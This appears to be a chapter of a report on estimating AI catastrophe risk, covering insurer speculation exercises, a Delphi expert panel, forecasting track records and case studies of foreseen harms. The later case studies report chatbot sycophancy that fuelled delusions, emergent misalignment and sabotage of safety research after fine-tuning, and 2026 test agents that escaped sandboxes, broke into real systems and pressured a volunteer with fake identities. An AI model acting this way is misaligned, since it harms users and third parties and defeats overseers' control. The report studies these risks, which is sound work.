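A similar defence is hard to build for AI. Physicists could draw on a natural experiment, because cosmic rays have been colliding with planets and stars for billions of years. There is no comparable record of advanced AI systems running for long periods without disaster, so if a safety argument is flawed, there is almost no evidence to limit estimates of the remaining risk. Arguments about AI safety are also seldom independent. For example, two reports by different teams may both assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

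The correction can be applied to that assumption directly. Suppose a company takes the 0.03% limit from its clean tests as the agent's failure rate. If there is a 5% chance that the agent recognises tests, and such an agent would fail on 2% of real orders, the expected rate is

0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.13%,

more than four times as high. Most of the increase comes from two numbers that the company has guessed, but leaving them out would amount to guessing that one of them is zero.

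### Pricing invented disasters

Carpenter and colleagues propose asking insurance underwriters, who estimate losses for a living, to estimate both the likelihood of catastrophes that have never happened and the losses they would cause. Their method, which they call dark speculation, is inspired by the US terrorism-insurance exercise that included the car bomb in Atlanta. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business income and the medical costs of injured workers across an area stretching about 10 kilometres downwind. They were not asked how likely the attack was, so the exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses, the easier half of the proposal.

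The process runs in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the story's probability over a given period and the losses if it happened.
3. The underwriters also follow real events and revise their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a total and publishes it with the story.
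5. The agency writes a new story, and the process starts again.

In one hypothetical story, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's help and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people use before the system closes. Each story must include at least one decision that could have prevented the loss, so that it also suggests a remedy. Here, the model's developer could watch for suspicious requests and alert the security agencies, which could then check laboratories for the necessary supplies.

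#### The loss model and the bias formula

The calculation extends the insurers' loss model, with λ again for the yearly rate of events and ξ for the average loss. Carpenter and colleagues calculate both separately for events that people have observed and events they have only imagined. The total is

λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined).

This total omits the risk from events that nobody has imagined. The full model also includes a slow drift in everyday losses, which the method omits by design.

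Suppose a country has four AI accidents a year that cost $50 million each, or $200 million in total. Underwriters also estimate that an imagined catastrophe would happen once in 50 years and cost $10 billion. This adds 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million, to the expected annual loss, bringing it to $400 million.

An analyst who does not take part in the exercise may still think of some imagined events. If π is the probability of doing so, the analyst's error on those events is

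(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

For an analyst with a one in four chance of thinking of the catastrophe, that comes to

(0.25 − 1) × 0.02 × $10 billion = −$150 million a year.

The analyst's expected estimate is $250 million instead of $400 million. If π is 1, the error disappears. Carpenter and colleagues add that the benefit of speculation is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks if ordinary analysts get better at imagining disasters on their own.

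#### Who checks the speculators?

The formula measures the analyst's error against the speculators' estimate rather than the true cost. Suppose the catastrophe would happen once in 500 years. Its true expected cost is then $20 million a year, and the correct total is $220 million. The analyst's estimate of $250 million is $30 million too high, while the speculators' is $180 million too high. Yet the formula assigns an error of $150 million to the analyst and none to the speculators. The negative bias follows from the definition, so it is not evidence that speculation improves accuracy.

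Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe "there is no reality check". They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that the errors average out to zero, which would make the estimates less precise without biasing them up or down. Vivid stories could easily violate this assumption, because details make a story more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has five independent details and each would be true of one attack in ten, the exact scenario has only 1/100,000 of the probability of an attack in general. An underwriter could give each of several such stories the probability of the whole category, and so count the same risk several times.

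The researchers offer several replies to the worry about inflated stories. An agency may write a terrifying scenario, but underwriters who had no part in writing it can judge it sceptically and give it a very low probability. Repetition also helps, because one exaggerated estimate has less influence on an average over many rounds, though it could do real damage early on. They argue that even a biased set of scenarios improves the assessment if it keeps adding new ones. They also warn regulators not to impose the strictest rules merely because someone has imagined the end of the world, and say the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

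Separation is the strongest of these replies, but its value depends on what the underwriters know. An underwriter who has priced thousands of fires can recognise an implausible story about a fire, but nobody has that much experience with AI-assisted attacks. If the underwriters read the same news as the writers, they may also share the same fears. The claim that biased speculation is better than none is weaker. It is plausible for finding hazards and thinking of remedies, but the example above shows that it can be false for estimating their cost.

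One partial check, suggested by Ord and colleagues, is to compare an estimate's predictions for smaller, more common disasters with the number that occur. Underwriters who price a $10 billion attack could also say how many $10 million attacks they expect each year. If they predict 50 and five happen, their estimate for the larger attack deserves less trust, although a good record on small attacks would not prove them right about large ones.

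The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently of one another and of the exercise. Real attackers copy successful methods, so one attack may quickly lead to others. An AI system trying to avoid detection might act in a way its overseers had not described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the work.

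Because these estimates are uncertain, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using bands of probability and severity, each perhaps a factor of ten wide, instead of single numbers. A catastrophe with an annual probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, has an expected cost between $100,000 and $10 million a year. That range is too wide to determine whether a $2 million safeguard is worth buying, but a $50,000 safeguard that removes most of the risk would be worth buying even at the low end of the range.

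### How insurers have treated AI losses

Insurers have reason to estimate AI risks carefully, since they lose money if they set premiums too low. In 2025 and 2026, they offered cover for some measurable failures and moved to exclude many of the rest.

In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had launched a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, to cover losses caused by badly performing AI tools such as customer-service chatbots. Armilla tests a model first, and the policy pays if the model later performs worse than expected. An insurer can price this risk because the failures are common enough to measure. If a chatbot answers 95% of test questions correctly, an insurer can detect a fall to 85% by asking a few hundred more.

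The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that three large US insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, so it could rule out claims only slightly connected to the technology. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, and these became available in January 2026.

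An insurer may exclude a risk because it cannot estimate the probability, or because it fears correlated failure, where thousands of customers claim at once because of the same faulty model. An exclusion therefore does not mean that the insurer expects large losses.

Many insurers similarly stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer the cover and committed the government to paying part of the largest losses. The Atlanta scenario exists because of that law. Insurers must take part in the exercise, and the government has a financial stake in the results. AI has no equivalent arrangement, so an insurer that doubts its estimate of an AI catastrophe can decline to cover it.

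## What expert panels and forecasters can tell us

Governments have to decide which AI hazards deserve money and attention, and they often ask experts. Expert estimates cost little to collect and can cover any event that someone can describe, including one that has never happened, but it is hard to know how far to trust them. Researchers have surveyed large panels about AI risk and scored forecasters on AI questions whose answers are now known.

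### The Delphi method

When experts discuss a question around a table, the most senior or most confident person can sway the rest. The Delphi method, which dates from the middle of the last century, is meant to prevent this. Organisers question the experts separately over several rounds:

1. Each expert answers the questions and gives reasons.
2. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the full spread of answers, along with the reasons.
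3. Each expert reads them and keeps or changes the original answer.
4. The organisers repeat the exchange, often for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

Under this arrangement, a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can change position without embarrassment. Exchanging reasons also clears up misunderstandings. If one expert puts the risk from AI weapons at 2% and another at 30%, their comments might show that one was thinking only of drones while the other included engineered viruses. Any gap that remains is probably a real disagreement. Agreement is harder to interpret, because experts who read the same comments may move their estimates towards the middle of the group without learning anything new about the risk.

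### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to rate the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

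For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, according to how likely each level seemed over the five years to September 2030. An expert who expected moderate damage but feared worse might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
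|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

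Experts filled in the scale for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that organisations and governments would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks still had a chance above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

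| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned goals or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

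### What the percentages mean

A reader could easily conclude from these figures that an AI catastrophe by 2030 is very likely. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, their combined probability would be only 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

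The catastrophic level also mixes very different outcomes, since a loss of $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to more than $10 trillion, at least 100 times the financial threshold. The lower threshold is useful because it can include slow harms that most company frameworks leave out. The bookkeeping errors in the earlier example cost $25 billion a year, or $125 billion over five years, so an expert could have counted them as a catastrophe. But a 12% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm may refer to very different outcomes than a 12% chance from weapons.

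The financial scale also has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They kept $10 billion as the upper limit of "severe", so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

Each percentage is an average across the experts, so a minority can pull it up. If eight experts on a panel of ten say 5% and two say 90%, the average is 22%, even though most of the panel thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The averages are least informative for the hazards with the least precedent, because the experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with some historical record, such as cybercrime.

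The panel may also have been unusually worried. People who are concerned about AI risk are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it, and these experts rated severity only in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Checking calibration means seeing whether, for example, about 20% of the events that forecasters give a 20% chance actually happen, and nobody can do that for AI catastrophes.

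The study ranks risks only coarsely, because the intervals for the top four overlap so much that their order could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depended on how the question was asked. Overreliance on AI was 20th by severity, but it came eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. A government could reasonably use the study to put weapons and dangerous capabilities near the top of its list, but not to decide which of them deserves more money.

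All the experts worked from the same 24 subdomains, so the study could rank those hazards but not identify new ones. Experts worried about a different hazard had to fit it into one of these subdomains or mention it in a comment. Some Delphi studies start with an open round in which experts propose the items they will later rate. Adding such a round would have taken little effort, and any proposal that fitted none of the 24 subdomains would have been a candidate for the list.

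### Forecasts with known answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants worked through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

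The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known, and the institute scored the forecasts for them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions concerned AI's performance on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the results AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
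|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. But both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not expect too little change in every field. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

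Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Anyone who commissions a forecast about AI should therefore ask for a group's median and compare it with a simple extrapolation.

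#### One-year forecasts

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted AI's progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

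| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

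These forecasters predicted test scores better than effects on the wider world. They underestimated how fast revenue would grow and overestimated how fast public concern would grow. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Their weaker record here is a bad sign for forecasts of new hazards, because harm depends on real-world effects.

The survey's median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during the year, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help, and the higher level may reflect caution rather than proof that they can. A similar question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

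#### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel called LEAP. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the independent evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which meant AI had already made about 84% of the expected gain.

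Even an accurate forecast can mislead. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI's agents solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

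The low forecast for 2027 will probably still count as correct. Under LEAP's rules, a problem is solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2% because of this rule. An official who took this as the chance that AI would be *able* to solve such a problem by 2027 would have been badly misinformed. Questions about AI hazards can mislead in the same way if they are resolved only after a court or a public inquiry confirms the cause.

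When no official body can settle a question, LEAP sometimes asks its panelists to predict what share of the panel will later agree that something has happened. The answers are forecasts of opinion, but *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, originally presented them as probabilities of the events themselves. The institute revised the announcement after critics pointed this out.

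A single median also doesn't show how widely experts disagree. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

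### Why rare catastrophes are different

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions in the 2022 tournament and their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so the short-range scores did not show whose warnings about catastrophe to believe.

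Rare events also give forecasters almost no feedback. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a certain kind of epidemic at 1.5% and another puts it at 0.3%. Each year without an epidemic multiplies the odds that the higher estimate is right by

0.985 ÷ 0.997 ≈ 0.988.

After ten years without an epidemic, the odds have fallen by only 11%. It would take about 190 such years to reduce them to a tenth of their original value. A forecaster who always predicted no epidemic would score almost perfectly over that time, but would give no warning if one came the next year.

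Good forecasters check exactly how a question will be settled, look for a trend and combine several people's estimates. These habits help to predict when a model will reach a given test score, although forecasters have often expected this to take longer than it did. They help much less with predicting whether anyone will use the model to cause a disaster, because there is no trend to extend and few past cases to learn from.

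### Conditional questions

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

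| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that make DNA to order | 0.4% |

The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

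The forecast of the date was wrong by at least five years, but the conditional answer was still useful. For a single forecaster who gives both figures, the overall risk is a weighted average,

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the chance that AI will have the capability and r is the risk if it does not. If p is 10%, r is about 0.17%. Once tests show that AI has the capability, the forecaster no longer needs to guess p, and the estimate rises to 1.5%, five times the original figure. A government that had asked only for the overall risk would have needed a new survey to learn this. One that had planned to look at the problem again in 2030 would have been years late.

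The two panels' figures are fairly close, given how different their questions were. An annual risk of 1.5% comes to about 7% over five years, a third of the 21% that the Delphi panel gave to weapons and cyberattacks. The Delphi figure also covers other weapons and any cyberattack that costs $100 billion, although its threshold for deaths is higher.

A conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of its condition. If AI matches virologists years early, its other abilities are probably ahead of schedule too, and the experts may have included that in the 1.5%. Learning that a model had passed the test might also have led them to consider the test less important. That view is harder to defend after *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which found that people with limited training in biology performed as well as experts or better with help from language models.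 But they did the tasks on computers, so the experiment did not show whether they could grow a virus.

Conditional questions can also help to value a safeguard. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since the epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, they would save an expected

0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 lives a year

or more. The details of the scenario matter here. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the safeguards on AI included a requirement that developers keep frontier models' weights private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can remove its protections. Some developers publish the weights of highly capable models, so the 0.4% figure describes a stricter policy than the present one.

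Analysts can make such forecasts easier to check by splitting a risk pathway into conditional questions. For the epidemic, they could ask how many novices would complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and how often DNA suppliers would miss a suspicious order. Researchers could answer both by experiment within a year or two, using harmless microbes and test orders. If suppliers missed far more orders than the experts had predicted, analysts would need to raise their estimate for the whole pathway, even though no epidemic had occurred. No experiment can show how many people would want to start an epidemic, so that part of the estimate would still depend on judgement.

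## Which AI harms were foreseen and which were not

Researchers who publish warnings about AI usually list harms that could happen and explain how, without the dates or probabilities that forecasting panels attach to their predictions. Some of these lists are now old enough to compare with what has happened since.

### Scoring a warning

Four questions make the comparison fairer:

1. Who described the harm, and where?
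2. How specific was the description?
3. How long before the first documented harm did it appear?
4. Did any developer or safety framework then test for it?

The fourth is on the list because an accurate warning protects nobody if no one acts on it.

People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it, and they read vague old statements as precise ones. The best protection is to use only text published before the event and add nothing to it.

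Counting only the correct warnings can also make a group's foresight look better than it was. Suppose a group lists 20 possible harms. Eight of them happen, and so do four that were not on the list. The group foresaw 8 of the 12 harms (67%), but only 8 of its 20 warnings (40%) came true. A group that reports only the first figure can raise it by listing more harms, however far-fetched.

The five cases below are well known and differ from one another, so they are useful for comparison but can't show how often AI harms are foreseen. Incident databases can't show this either, because they over-represent cases that attract publicity.

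### Two early lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023. It covers only deliberate attacks, leaving out accidents and dangers that arise without anyone intending harm, such as a race between developers. Its 26 authors offered their scenarios as illustrations rather than firm forecasts, and expected criminals to invent uses the group had not thought of.

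Some of the scenarios proved to be poor predictions. In one, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb enters a German ministry unnoticed, works alongside the other robots and then kills the finance minister. No attack like that became public in the following five years.

DeepMind researchers wrote the other list between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks and marks each one "observed" or "anticipated", so its predictions are unusually easy to check against later events. The researchers excluded risks that depended on abilities several years away, and warned that they would probably miss others that would become apparent only over time.

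A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, June 2022), defined an observed risk as one that language models had already shown, and an anticipated risk as one likely enough to deserve attention. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed between the two versions, but the evidence hardly changed. Both cite a student who used GPT-3 to write a convincing fake blog post in 2020. The "observed" label therefore meant only that a model could produce disinformation, whether or not that disinformation had hurt anyone.

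### Fraud and phishing

Phishing messages trick people into handing over money or passwords. Criminals used to choose between sending a crude message to many people and using skilled labour to tailor a message to one person, which is called spear phishing. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would let criminals send tailored messages to many people. In a hypothetical example, a gang sends a million crude emails and one recipient in 100,000 pays, so it gets 10 victims. If it instead writes 100 tailored messages by hand and fools 5% of the recipients, it gets 5. If AI lets it send 10,000 tailored messages that work equally well, it gets 500.

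*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that attackers would no longer need to speak the victim's language, that cloned voices would help them impersonate people, and that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video call. It identified no documented criminal attack that used AI, though security researchers had built a system that wrote tailored tweets to get people to click a link.

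In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to help email scammers by making their text more persuasive and automating the conversation that follows, because sending email was already almost free. At the time, most scams switched to a human once the victim replied. Weidinger and colleagues marked this risk as anticipated, and it kept that label in 2022.

The first well-known case came in March 2019, when the head of a British energy firm sent about €220,000 to a fraudster who sounded like the boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer believed that the caller had used AI. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The phishing prediction also has experimental support. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of participants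 clicked on a link in emails that AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

This is the clearest success of the five. Brundage and colleagues described the crime, the method and the economics before any known case. They were vaguer about timing, since "eventually" sets no deadline, and the video call came almost a year after the five-year period they considered had ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the total damage from these scams is still unclear. None of the three company frameworks discussed earlier sets a threshold for ordinary fraud, probably because a single scam is too small to count as a catastrophe.

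### Chatbots that flatter their users

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues gave an example of the risk of trusting a humanlike chatbot. An anxious user asks for therapy, and the chatbot falsely claims to be a qualified therapist and starts a session. They noted that people respond socially to such systems even when they know they are talking to software, and that false answers can strengthen beliefs people already hold. They also reported that when doctors asked a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, it replied "I think you should".

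The 2022 version left out risks that depend on a specific application, such as its example of a psychotherapy chatbot. But the risks of using a chatbot for therapy were not limited to specialized applications, because people also took their troubles to general-purpose chatbots, which nobody had designed or tested as therapists.

A more specific warning came in August 2023, when the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a journal editorial that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. AI researchers had by then also measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Both the delusion risk and sycophancy had therefore been described in print well before April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT.

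OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened:

1. The company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers to which users gave a thumbs-up.
2. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.
3. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it.
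4. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, on 24 and 25 April.
5. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the chatbot had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

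OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a hazard. Staff had discussed it in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. But no test before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Trials with real users did not reveal the problem either, because people tend to like being agreed with.

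The restored version did not end the problem. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. He had died about two weeks *before* the April update. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is

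0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people.

The figure measures how many people in distress were talking to a chatbot, but not how many of them got worse or better because of it.

### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means giving it a small amount of extra training for a particular purpose. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code had also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account.

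Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and receives code with a hidden security flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone unhappy with their husband consider hiring a killer. On questions the researchers selected for the test, 20% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The share rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Because the questions were selected, these rates don't show how often an ordinary user would see such replies.

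Models in two control groups did not change in this way. One group was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code given to users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

Owain Evans, who led the emergent misalignment research, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that had predicted the result. Before publication, his team ran a small survey of researchers who had not heard the result, and they did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the effect, which is probably the same survey.

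*On Emergent Misalignment* describes how people on Twitter responded to the announcement by saying that everyone had expected the result. Evans could answer that researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected it. Without the survey, later papers might have described the hazard as obvious. Few researchers collect predictions in advance, although doing so takes little effort.

Emergent misalignment is the only one of the five hazards that nobody seems to have imagined, and the only one that researchers found before it was known to have harmed anyone outside a laboratory. More realistic examples followed. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, then misbehaved more widely and tried to sabotage safety research when the team put it to work on a real project. Anthropic also trained some internal models to answer every request,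 so that it could measure their dangerous abilities, and discovered that they had unintentionally become somewhat misaligned.

Many frameworks already listed misalignment as a danger, and developers had tests for it, but nobody knew that a narrow coding exercise was a reason to run those tests.

### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had entered real computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reviews the early cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

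| Disclosure | What happened | What the agents had been told or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and OpenAI, 16–21 July | Two OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days | To solve an internal hacking challenge; they had no permission to reach the internet |
| Anthropic, late July | Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations, in six test runs | That the setting was simulated and had no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error |
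| UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | Agents took 17 unsanctioned actions; in the most serious case, one invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code | Internet access, with the developers' usual filters against misuse switched off |

The volunteer refused, and the UK institute found no evidence of harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, software that Claude uploaded ran on 15 computers belonging to strangers. Claude had reasoned that the action would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then decided that the setting must be staged.

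Such events were rare in testing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about 1 in 23,500. An auditor who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. There had been an earlier sign at OpenAI, where previous models had met the same barrier and given up. Recording the barriers that models probe, as well as those they break, might have drawn attention to it.

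By early September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same. IST had asked in August whether it was a coincidence that all the cases came from two developers. With four developers involved, the cases seem much more likely to reflect a shared weakness in how companies test capable agents.

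#### Unprecedented or expected?

The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* reports that the incident was "described as unprecedented". AI wrote that summary from news coverage, so it is better evidence of how the press saw the incident than of any official judgement. IST takes the opposite view in the title of its publication.

IST has some grounds for this. In April and June 2025 it ran exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at a frontier AI company, and it concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. In February 2026 it published a list of warning signs, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and a severity scale from 0 to 5. It places the summer's incidents at Level 2, where several warning signs appear together outside the test environment.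 The exercises ended about ten months before the earliest known incident, in April 2026, and the weakness they exposed was one of the causes. IST found that none of the tests it reviewed had real-time monitoring.

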